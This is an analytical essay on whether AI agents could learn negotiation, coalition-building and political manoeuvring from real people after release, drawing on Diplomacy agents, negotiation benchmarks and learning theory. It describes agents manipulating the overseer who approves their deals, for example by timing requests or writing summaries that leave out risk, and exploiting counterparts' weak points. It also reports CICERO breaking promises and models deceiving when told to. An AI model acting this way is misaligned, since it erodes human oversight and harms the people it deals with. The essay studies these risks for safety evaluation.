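# AI agents that learn negotiation, coalition building and political skill from real people: the risks

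## What strategic social skills are and what it means to learn them in use

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and messages, with little step-by-step instruction. Much of the work that companies would like to give such agents involves dealing with other people, such as buying, selling, scheduling and settling disputes. Doing this work well takes strategic social skill, which is the ability to reach a goal through the choices of other people who have their own goals and respond to one's actions. This definition excludes much of what people usually call social skill, such as writing a kind letter, which, unlike making an offer to a supplier, doesn't require planning for the other person's counter-move.

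Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. The risk is largely that an agent will learn some of its social skill after release, from the people it deals with, when those tests can no longer detect it. How likely that is depends partly on whether such skills need practice in the real world, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most skills do. Judging that claim requires agreeing on what the skills are and what would count as learning them.

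### Four kinds of skill

The simplest case of persuasion is changing one belief in one person. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, defines persuasion as one person or group altering the beliefs of another. For AI systems, it drops the usual requirement of intent, because a chatbot can change a user's mind without anyone intending it. A persuader needs a reasonable guess about what the listener believes and what would change that belief, and often learns within one conversation whether the guess was right.

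Negotiation involves two or more parties and ends with or without a deal. The parties don't have to change their beliefs much to reach one. A supplier, for example, can sign while still thinking the price is too low. A negotiator needs to estimate what the other side will do if the talks fail, judge when to concede, and avoid revealing the worst terms it would accept.

Coalition building involves several parties whose promises depend on each other. One will join only if a second does, and the second is waiting for a third. The order in which they are approached matters, and so does a reputation for keeping promises, since news of a broken one spreads. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players make plans with each other in private, is a small-scale version.

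Political manoeuvring goes on for months or years, while alliances change and people fight over the rules, including who votes, what reaches the agenda and whose signature a decision needs. The political scientist William Riker called this part of politics "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments as examples. Someone can be very good at this without persuading anyone, so an experiment on how far a short chat moves an opinion is poor evidence about an agent's political skill.

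Management researchers call much of this mixture political skill. Waring, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Political Skills and Behaviours*, interviewed 66 leaders in England's National Health Service. They refer to an older definition by Ferris and colleagues, who describe political skill as understanding others at work and using that understanding to influence them towards one's own goals or the organisation's. Ferris and colleagues divide the skill into social astuteness, interpersonal influence, networking ability and apparent sincerity, which is the skill of appearing to have integrity, whatever end that serves. In their interviews, the health leaders put more weight on understanding local politics and finding plans that competing groups could accept.

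### How an agent is trained and what it can keep

Direct experience was these healthcare leaders' main source of political skill, according to *Acquiring and developing healthcare leaders' political skills* (Waring, Bishop and colleagues, 2022). Most recalled a moment of political awakening, often one that involved a blunder, and fewer than 15 of the 66 described any formal training in political skill. Learning in use, where doing the work changes the person who does it, is therefore ordinary for people.

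A language model does not change in that way by default. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing, and the developer adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. Post-training then makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

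The developer normally freezes a model's weights at release. An agent is such a model plus software that lets it send messages, open files and continue from one step to the next. While working on a task, the model can use any text the software gives it, including everything said so far. When the task ends, that text is gone and the weights are unchanged.

An agent with frozen weights can still behave quite differently in December from how it behaved in January if it can write notes and the software shows it those notes at the start of the next task. Continual learning is the general term for lasting changes to an agent during deployment, whether in its stored notes or in its weights. The ways this can happen differ in how easily a person can inspect the result.

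### A purchasing agent for a group of hospitals

An invented case makes the definitions easier to test. A group of hospitals uses an agent to negotiate contracts for supplies ranging from surgical gloves to infusion pumps. The agent writes to suppliers' sales staff, who are its counterparts. It must also deal with other departments, because getting a good price on gloves may require surgeons at four sites to accept the same brand. It writes notes after each negotiation and reads them before the next. It cannot sign anything, and a purchasing manager, who is the overseer, must approve each deal.

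All four skills are useful here. The agent persuades a pharmacist that a substitute product is safe, bargains over price, and assembles a group of departments that will each commit if the others do. If it proposes a change to the approval procedure, it is also engaging in politics. All of this is live interaction, meaning that the agent deals with real people whose decisions have real consequences.

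### Being able and being inclined

If the agent gets better prices after a year, it may have become more skilful, or more willing to use methods it could have used all along. Evaluation researchers call the first a change in capability and the second a change in propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two differently. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes with the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. The paper models a propensity by multiplying two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the propensity lies within a band. For example, a buyer can do badly by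 avoiding all risk or by being reckless.

They illustrate why both matter with a system that has high communication skill but a low tendency to manipulate, which they expect to succeed less often at persuasion tasks. The best evidence doesn't fit this expectation well, though the expectation sounds right. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make decisions about public policy, money or health. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group only read cards that leaned towards one side.

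On public policy, the one subject for which the researchers counted tactics in the real conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one in the first group and 8.8% in the second. Both groups shifted more than the card readers on three of the four measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other, even though the model's propensity to use the tactics was more than three times as high in the first group. In finance and health, explicit instructions did help on some measures of belief. The hospitals therefore cannot tell whether the agent has turned manipulative just from whether successful deals rise or stay flat, so someone has to look at the messages as well as the prices.

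### New ability or old ability brought out

Acquisition, in the strict sense, means that the agent lastingly gains an ability that no prompt could have brought out at release. Elicitation brings out an ability the agent already had. The two can be very hard to tell apart from outside. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one may give identical results before training, and that both may improve with more data.

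Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that elicitation can look like the sudden appearance of a new skill. They analyse a common form of reinforcement learning in which a penalty, of strength β, keeps the model close to its starting point. A rare response overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the common one was at the start. If the model starts out a thousand times likelier to open with a polite request than with a bluff, and β is 0.1, the bluff needs an advantage of about 0.7 to overtake the request. At an advantage of 1.0, the trained model bluffs about twenty-two times as often as it makes the request. An observer would report a new skill, although the model could already bluff before training. Li and Liu reserve "creation" for training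 that extends what a model can practically produce within a limited number of attempts, for example through interaction or new information.

The purchasing agent is a harder case because its weights never change. In June it writes a note that when a supplier calls an offer final, it should ask what would have to be different for next year's contract. After that, it gets better prices. But negotiation manuals are full of such advice, and the model was very probably trained on some of them, so it is unclear whether the agent already had the skill in January.

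One workable test compares the agent that has the note with the January agent, as released and with an empty memory. Testers tell the January agent in general terms to bargain hard, allow it many attempts, and have both versions negotiate with suppliers that neither has met. If the January agent does as well, the note only brought out what it could already do. If no prompt closes the gap, that is evidence that the agent acquired a skill, though weaker evidence, since the testers may have missed a prompt that would have worked. The suppliers must be unfamiliar because some of what the agent has learned since release, such as that one sales manager can discount only in the last week of March, helps with only one counterpart.

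Donoway and colleagues offer a more exact measure of learning, which is the amount of reusable information that training has added to a model. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error when it first sees the example, subtract the finished model's error on fresh examples, and add up the differences. A latent skill may take very little data to bring out. But the measure covers only changes to weights, so it cannot show whether an agent that learns by writing notes has gained a new skill or is using a latent one.

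Testers could in principle have found a dormant skill before release, but not one that the agent acquired afterwards.

### Influence and manipulation

A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about nearly every part of this definition, and whether some ordinary behaviour counts as manipulation depends on which definition is used. For example, the purchasing agent might start sending most of its deals for approval late on Friday, a few hours before the old contract lapses. Every figure in the paperwork is correct, but the manager signs more of the deals without asking questions.

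Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this account, the Friday habit probably counts, because the manager can see the deadline but perhaps not the pattern. It would stop counting once a colleague pointed the pattern out, even if the manager went on signing in a hurry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related objection that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are plain to see.

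A rival account treats manipulation as trickery. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. The manager believes nothing false, but Noggle also includes misdirected attention, so whether this was manipulation depends on whether the Friday deadline drew the manager's attention away from the terms. The account fits Iago well but is hard to apply to peer pressure, which need not trick anyone. Faden, Beauchamp and King focus instead on pressure that stops short of coercion, and on their view the deadline is a fairly clear case of manipulation. Cohen, in a 2025 book, denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions and instead describes cases as more or less similar to typical ones.

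Writers on AI also disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties manipulation to the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, and Akbulut and colleagues to deliberately bypassing the target's capacity to reason. An open appeal to guilt could count as manipulation on the second view but not on the first.

The word "deliberately" is also a problem, because perhaps nobody planned the Friday habit and the agent just repeated what had led to approvals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever produce more of some behaviour, and finds no agreed answer on whether that is manipulation. Under Klenk's proposal, a manipulator disregards whether its method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This fits such systems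 best because it requires only indifference and no plan. For an agent that learns from results, it seems wiser to define manipulation by how the influence works than by what anyone intended.

The agent's relationship to the other person also matters. Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of a particular relationship. A supplier's negotiator expects the agent to hide the highest price it will pay, and likewise hides the lowest price the supplier will take. The manager, however, expects the agent to share whatever bears on the decision.

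### What the agent might learn in a year

Much of what the agent would write in its notes is harmless. It might record that one supplier's sales office answers faster before nine, that the finance department rejects any form without a cost code, or that a certain representative dislikes phone calls.

The agent might also learn things the hospitals are paying for, such as which "final" offers tend to be final, or that surgeons accept a change of glove more readily after a trial on one ward. It might find that two sites will pool their orders if each sees the other's commitment in writing. These are strategic social skills, and some would carry over to other employers and purposes, so they are worth recording even though they have not yet made anyone worse off.

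The worrying lessons concern people's weak points and the checks on the agent itself. An agent might note that a young saleswoman concedes when she fears losing the account, or that the infection-control nurse doesn't object if she isn't copied in. It might also learn that the manager reads only the first page, or that a committee would raise the limit on contract size if a popular consultant asked. Any of these lessons could improve the agent's results for months before anyone complained.

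Many of the agent's notes would be hard to sort. For example, "The manager prefers a one-page summary" describes a courtesy if the page includes the main risk of the deal. But if the agent has found that short summaries win approval because they leave the risk out, the same note describes how to get a deal past the only person who can stop it.

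## The argument that these skills can only be learned among real people

If the hospitals' purchasing agent could have learned everything in its notes before release, the developer could have tested for it then. Reed gives a reason to think the agent could not have. He argues that AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre would get better only at what they could practise there. His essay disputes the broader expectation that such systems would improve one another until they were better than people at everything. His examples of what they could not practise include political tasks, such as negotiating with the Houthis or becoming president of the United States. He warns readers that his claims are bombastic and calls one of them partly a guess, but the steps of his argument are clear enough to check one by one.

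### Practice, records and simulation

Reed starts from the claim that getting good at most things takes practice. As evidence, he cites the uneven abilities of AI models, which could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were not close to being able to practise law and still lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, where an engineer spends a week on a task that fixes a single failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills do not transfer far beyond what a model has practised. His evidence comes from the training methods of early 2026, and skills might transfer further with other methods.

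Reed next argues that, for most tasks, the text models learn from consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of anyone doing the task. Programming is the exception, because code is the work itself and the internet holds an enormous archive of it. He compares learning politics from biographies to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help where there is no relevant data.

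This step is weaker for negotiation than for most of Reed's examples. A purchasing department does much of its bargaining by email, and those emails are the negotiation, much as code is the program. Archives of them exist, though they are private and leave out the phone calls. The step is stronger for political manoeuvring, since people who are lining up votes often take care not to write down what matters most.

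Reed doubts that simulating the people instead would work, partly because a developer who never sees real outcomes cannot tell whether the simulation teaches the right thing. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Simulated people can mislead in the same way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments with strategic games, reports that language models tend to play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do. An agent that had practised only on such models would be badly prepared for an unfair and inconsistent supplier.

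Reed's other doubt, which he calls more speculative, is that some of the information does not exist until people act, an idea he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they do, so nobody can collect this information beforehand. A surgeon may not have decided what to accept in return for giving up a favourite brand of glove until someone proposes to take it away.

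An agent that doesn't know what the surgeon would accept may still be a skilled negotiator. Good human negotiators also start out without knowing this, and part of their skill is finding out. An agent might learn how to find out from other people's negotiations, and then need only a short conversation to learn about this surgeon.

### Three readings of the conclusion

Reed concludes that the data for most skills outside programming will become available only through deployment. This could mean three things, only one of which would rule out any testing of these skills before release.

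The weakest reading of the argument is that an agent needs data about real people. The premises about practice and missing records support this claim. But a developer can get such data without releasing the agent, by buying email archives or by paying people to negotiate while it records them. Reed allows for this in a footnote. He imagines an AI company building its own factories and fitting the workers with cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. Training would still end before release, so testers could examine the finished agent first.

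A stronger reading is that the agent needs data on how people respond to it in particular. The premise about simulation supports this reading, provided that people treat the agent differently than they treat each other, and there is some evidence that they do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid people to play a game in which the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess. Players who think further ahead guess lower, and if everyone reasons fully, everyone guesses zero. The same people guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero credited the models with strong reasoning and, unexpectedly, a tendency to cooperate. The game differs from bargaining, but if salespeople also reason differently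 about AI buyers, recordings of human buyers will be a poor guide to how salespeople will respond to the agent. A developer could address this by running a trial with volunteers, training on the results, and testing the agent before general release.

The strongest reading is that the agent must learn during deployment. Reed's main premises do not establish this, because a developer can use data from one model's deployment to train the next model in the laboratory, then freeze and test it as usual. The strongest reading also requires that people keep changing how they respond because of what the agent does, so that last year's data is out of date. Reed mentions something close to this in the same footnote, crediting Herbie Bradley with the idea that the tasks in an economy may shift as AI systems take them on.

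### A bargaining game

A simple game shows how much that addition matters. Two sides divide 100, and each names the share it wants without seeing the other's demand. Each side gets what it asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

If a seller will ask for 30, a buyer does best to ask for 70, and if the buyer will ask for 70, the seller can do no better than to ask for 30. Game theorists call a pair of choices like this, where neither side gains by changing alone, an equilibrium. Every other pair that adds up to exactly 100, such as 50 and 50, is also an equilibrium. The rules do not favour any of them, so people need a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, describes a convention as a feature of joint behaviour that, once both sides know it, is enough for them to coordinate.

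Now suppose a developer trains an agent by self-play, with copies of the agent on both sides. Early in training, the copies settle by chance on 70 for the buyer and 30 for the seller. Every negotiation in training ends in a deal that uses up the whole 100, so nothing looks wrong. The people the agent meets after release expect an even split. As a buyer, the agent asks for 70 while the human seller asks for 50, so both get nothing. As a seller, it asks for 30 while the human buyer asks for 50, so it gets 30 and leaves 20 unclaimed. Its average across the two roles falls from 50 in training to 15 with people.

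Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, produced this kind of failure in computer games. In one, ten agents had to cross a grid without colliding. Agents from separate training runs learned to keep to different sides of the road, and those with incompatible conventions did badly together. The researchers then added a small sample of recorded moves from the group the agent would join, and trained the agent to match those moves as well as to play well. This greatly raised the chance that it learned the right convention, even in a game where ordinary self-play rarely found it. The sample was too small to teach the game by imitation alone, but it only had to show which equilibrium the group was using.

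A few dozen records of human demands would fix the bargaining agent's problem in the same way, and the agent could learn more from them than the convention of splitting evenly. Suppose the records show that 90 per cent of sellers ask for only 40 and the rest ask for 50. A buyer who asks for 50 always gets it, while one who asks for 60 gets it nine times in ten, for an average of 54. Asking for 60 yields more on average whenever more than five in six sellers ask for only 40, so the agent can learn to demand more than an even split without having dealt with anyone.

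Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group's conventions are stable, which fails if sellers tell each other about the agent's demands. Suppose that after some months of facing demands for 60, only 70 per cent of sellers still ask for 40. Demanding 60 now brings in 42 on average, so the agent should go back to 50, but based on the old records it would still demand 60. In this case it needs live data on people who have already met it or heard about it to correct itself.

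Even here the need may not last. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a study of predictions that change what they predict, calls a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the behaviour that its release causes. Retraining such a model on new data would not change it. Whether repeated retraining produces a stable model depends on how strongly people react. The standard condition, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises it, is that the data must shift little when the model changes, relative to how sharply the model's error curves upward around its best settings.

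The sellers illustrate both outcomes. If the share of soft sellers falls only from 90 to 85 per cent, a demand for 60 still brings in 51 on average, and the agent can stop learning. If the share falls to 70 per cent whenever the agent asks for 60, and returns to 90 whenever it asks for 50, each demand becomes the worse choice soon after the agent adopts it. An agent that retrains on last month's data will then keep switching between the two demands for as long as it operates.

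People can also adapt in the agent's favour. Once a supplier learns that the agent always asks for 70 and never moves, the supplier does better to give in and take 30 than to hold out and get nothing. So an agent with frozen weights and no memory could get better deals every year because the people around it had learned, and its results would look like those of an agent that had acquired a skill.

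### How much real data would be enough

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, answers arguments like Reed's. Forethought agrees that AI systems will need real-world data to learn real jobs, but expects them to need little of it. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes, and in reinforcement learning they may take hundreds or thousands of steps before receiving any reward. Forethought thinks that automated AI researchers could find far more efficient ways of learning through research done entirely inside data centres.

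The reply depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people now use it for string theory. An efficient learning algorithm that developers create using digital tasks should therefore also work on jobs that played no part in its development. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience.

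Reed had already objected that nobody can judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to try it on. In reply, Forethought proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, checking it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or an online game, and adding a few real tasks. This seems a good answer for most work, but strategic social skill is a harder case because the other party, unlike accounting software, has goals and reacts.

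Other agents do react, however. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, share Reed's view that a fixed body of data limits what a system can learn. They note that no algorithm trained on everything known before the double-slit experiment could have predicted its result. But they propose getting new data from societies of interacting agents, where each agent's improvement sets a new problem for the others. They also point out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. An untrained agent that started with hard negotiations against professionals would have the same problem. Agents could learn much of the strategic skill by practising with each other, then use recordings to learn the human conventions that such practice gets wrong.

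Forethought's 300 years of recordings would show how people deal with each other, so they would satisfy only the weakest reading of Reed's conclusion. Forethought itself expects slower progress on skills specific to one role, which the AI would learn by shadowing the one person who does the job. One commenter on the essay accepted the point about algorithms but was unsure what it implied for social influence.

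If Forethought is right, live practice becomes less necessary but also more productive. One route it describes is much better in-context learning, in which a system learns a job while doing it and its weights stay fixed. Such an agent might acquire a negotiating skill from a handful of real deals in the weeks after release. Commercial pressure could also favor live practice. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data, and it expects many firms to prefer an exclusive arrangement in which the AI learns their work and uses that knowledge nowhere else. Agents would then do much of their learning inside each customer's business, even if they could have learned the same things in a laboratory.

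In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan (2025) disagree about the same question, using self-driving cars and travel-booking agents as examples. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI systems to learn to handle unusual cases, but thinks this learning will often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. That takes time, and people may not want a system to make its mistakes on them. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A poor summary from a research tool wastes a few minutes, but an agent that offends a head of department may not get a second chance with that person.

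Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, replies that practice on easy tasks may reduce the amount of real experience needed. After ten million attempts at video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. How long it takes to gather 10,000 examples depends on how many copies are learning. A purchasing agent that handled 400 contracts a year would need 25 years, while a hundred such agents that pooled what they learned would need three months.

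Narayanan also doubts that some abilities exist in the abstract. Running a successful company means having an edge over others trying to do the same, so he asks what advantage a copy of an AI that is good at it can have over everyone else using AI. The same applies to negotiation and politics, where a tactic loses value as other people learn to expect it. This supports the strongest reading better than anything in Reed's main argument, although it does not show how often an agent would have to relearn.

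Reed and Cotra both regard a need for real-world data as good news because it would slow progress. Cotra adds that harms would first appear in smaller forms, while there was still time to respond. The need does seem to be good news for society as a whole, but not for a developer who relies on tests before release.

Narayanan says the experiment that would do most to change his mind is one that develops a real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. The progress agents have already made in games such as Diplomacy, and in negotiation and persuasion experiments, is therefore evidence in the dispute.

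### How people learn to negotiate

The English health service leaders mentioned earlier said they learned most of their political skill from experience, but such accounts are weak evidence that they could not have learned it another way. The evidence from experiments on teaching is more mixed.

Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven (2003), in *Learning Negotiations Skills*, compared four ways of training negotiators. Some trainees learned general principles, some found out after a negotiation what the other side had wanted, some compared cases that shared a principle, and some watched skilled negotiators. Watching skilled negotiators and comparing cases each led to better deals for both sides than experience alone did. The other two methods did not differ significantly from experience alone or from any other method.

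This fits Reed's premise that advice is a poor substitute for a record of the task. It also counts against the idea that these skills can only be learned through live practice, since trainees who watched a record did better than those who practised without teaching. But the trainees had dealt with other people all their lives, so they may have learned more from watching than a system without that background would.

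The trainees who watched improved the most but were the least able to explain what they had learned, so some negotiating skill is tacit. An agent that has frozen weights and learns only by writing notes may struggle to retain such skill, while one whose weights change could store it in a form that no overseer can read.

Practice still matters. In *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, Van Boven and Thompson (2003) studied negotiators' mental models, or how they understood the task. Training through experience was more likely than instruction to give people a model like that of negotiators who had reached the best possible settlements. After ten weeks of this training, people's models were also more abstract than those of successful novices, as one would hope if the skill is to carry over to new cases. Neither study shows that the experience has to come from dealings with real consequences.

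### Slow and noisy feedback

Experience can also teach people the wrong things. Kahneman had spent his career documenting experts' errors and Klein their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for real skill. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the learner needs long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care can recognise an infection in a newborn before blood tests detect it, because both conditions hold. People who pick individual shares cannot develop a comparable skill, however long they do it.

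People can learn a skill even when chance affects the results. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as learnable because good moves reliably improve the odds, even when they fail. Persuasion and negotiation are probably learnable too. Feedback on persuasion comes quickly, and negotiators get an answer within days or weeks, though they usually don't find out what the other side would have accepted.

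Their clearest example of a task that can't be learned is long-term political forecasting. The experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Political manoeuvring is somewhat easier to learn, because it often requires forecasting the next vote rather than the next decade. But its feedback is poor. If the purchasing agent helps to change who sits on a committee, the effect may not show for two years, and by then the hospitals have a new budget and a new chief executive.

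This makes learning from results slow. Suppose one way of presenting a proposal wins approval 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, an agent would need nearly 400 attempts with each to tell them apart reliably. That would take about two years for an agent that made 400 proposals a year, and almost two centuries for one that put four rule changes a year to a committee. Committee members do give reasons for their votes, which speeds up learning, but in politics the stated reason is often not the real one.

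The features of politics that make learning among real people more necessary also make it less effective. Records are thin, each organisation has its own alliances, and people respond to what the agent does, so the agent has reason to learn while it works with them. But it gets few results this way, they arrive late, and each has many possible causes.

An agent may also cause the outcomes it predicts. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor who could tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. Similarly, an agent might expect a head of department to oppose a plan and leave that person out of the early discussions. If it then meets opposition, it will record that it was right. Such an agent would become more confident without becoming politically skilled, and it could do a good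 deal of damage.

An AI system might cope with noise better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. They did well largely because they picked up weak clues and used them consistently. A system that pooled results from a thousand committees could find patterns that no politician would see in a lifetime. But formulas need many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Committees differ, and opponents who notice that a method works will change how they respond to it.

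## How much agents learn from records, simulations and games

Agents can learn at least some strategic social skill without live practice. Researchers have tested how laboratory-trained agents perform with real people in a board game, business-school exercises and political arguments. Agents that had learned only from copies of themselves did badly, but training on recorded human play largely fixed this. In short conversations, today's models match or beat skilled people.

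### Learning Diplomacy from other people's games

The board game Diplomacy was the first good test of how well agents learn to negotiate and build coalitions. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order names the exact move that player makes, so allies must have the same move in mind. In much of the research, players could not talk and could signal only through their moves.

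Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without records of human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy it beat top human players, with an average score of 78 per cent after a correction for luck. DORA had never seen how people cooperate, which didn't matter in a two-player game with no allies but did in the seven-player game. One DORA playing against six copies of an agent built from human games scored 11 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent expected if all seven were equally strong. One of those human-based agents playing against six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent.

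DORA had learned to play very well with copies of itself. When the researchers trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only about 3 to 8 per cent in games with six copies of the other. As in the bargaining game described earlier, the copies had settled on conventions that other players did not share.

The agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) started from a model that imitated recorded human play, and searched for better moves during each turn. It ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular Diplomacy website. Agents that started from human play and then trained by self-play drifted away from human conventions as training went on.

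Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a penalty to stop the drift. The agent maximises its expected score minus λ times the distance between its play and a model of human play. This resembles the penalty in Li and Liu's analysis that keeps a model close to its starting point. Once planning has settled, the agent picks each move with probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where τ is how often people would choose the move and Q is its expected score.

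Suppose people choose a safe move 90 per cent of the time and a bold move 10 per cent of the time, and the bold move is worth 0.1 more. The agent plays the bold move about 23 per cent of the time with λ at 0.1, and almost always with λ at 0.01. The researchers' agent, Diplodocus, planned as if the other players stuck to human habits to varying degrees, but chose most of its own moves with a very small λ. This let it play strong moves while still expecting the other players to move like humans.

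They tested it in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

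The agent needed data about people, which is consistent with the weakest reading of Reed's conclusion. But it could get that data from old games and never had to practise with a person.

### CICERO and its promises

Meta's next Diplomacy agent, CICERO, also had to talk to the other players. It combined a language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 recorded online games, with a planner that stayed close to human play. On each turn the planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what everyone would do, then chose CICERO's moves. The language model wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed those that made no sense or revealed too much. In 2022, Meta's researchers reported in Science that CICERO had played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more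 than one game.

CICERO's developers also described it as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. They had designed its messages to match what it planned to do at the time. But it made a new plan each turn, so it could make a promise it intended to keep and break it one turn later. Peter Park and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey of AI deception that the game records showed worse behavior than this. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea and then promised to help England if anyone moved there, which a change of plan between turns would not explain.

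A second dispute was over how much of CICERO's success came from talking to other players. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between CICERO and people. They found that CICERO consistently outplayed people because of its tactics, but was still weak at deceiving and persuading them. CICERO is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn from records how to coordinate with people, but weaker evidence that it can learn the political skills for which Diplomacy is famous.

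### Alliances in a simpler game

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game that depends less on tactics and more on talk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of holding two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so information is worth trading. They can talk in private, for up to eight messages at a time, but the game doesn't enforce their agreements. They can also send troops to strengthen an opponent.

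In each of 82 games, one person from the researchers' university played against three language models. The people won 41.5 per cent of the time. When an assortment of models played from the same starting positions, they won 22.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of them, won 44.6 per cent, which was not statistically different from the people's rate. Both the people and Gemini were playing against models, so these results do not show how Gemini would do against three people.

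The assorted models also got much better without any training when their instructions changed. On a larger set of starting positions, they won 22.2 per cent of games at first, 30.9 per cent with an added instruction to negotiate more aggressively, and 32.7 per cent with an instruction to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations in which the agent sent a deceptive message, judging by its own written reasoning, rose from 21 to 83 per cent. The instructions drew out abilities the models already had, so an evaluator who had tested them only with neutral instructions would have underestimated them.

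### Business students and hard bargains

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set GPT-5 against students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. In one exercise, the students always played the seller of a property and GPT-5 the buyer. They bargained over the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. Over 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus, though its role as buyer may account for part of its larger share.

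In the other exercise, the two sides negotiated seven issues in a job offer, and both could gain by conceding what mattered less to them. The students, who had just been taught this kind of negotiation, took 53.8 per cent of the surplus over 40 deals, a lead small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 had taken no course and had not practised with these students. Its only help was software that prompted it to track what the other side wanted and to plan each round.

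The same software helped weaker models more. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a different job offer, they achieved 80 per cent of the possible joint gain without the software and 90 per cent with it. Pairs of students achieved 87 per cent. GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent without the software.

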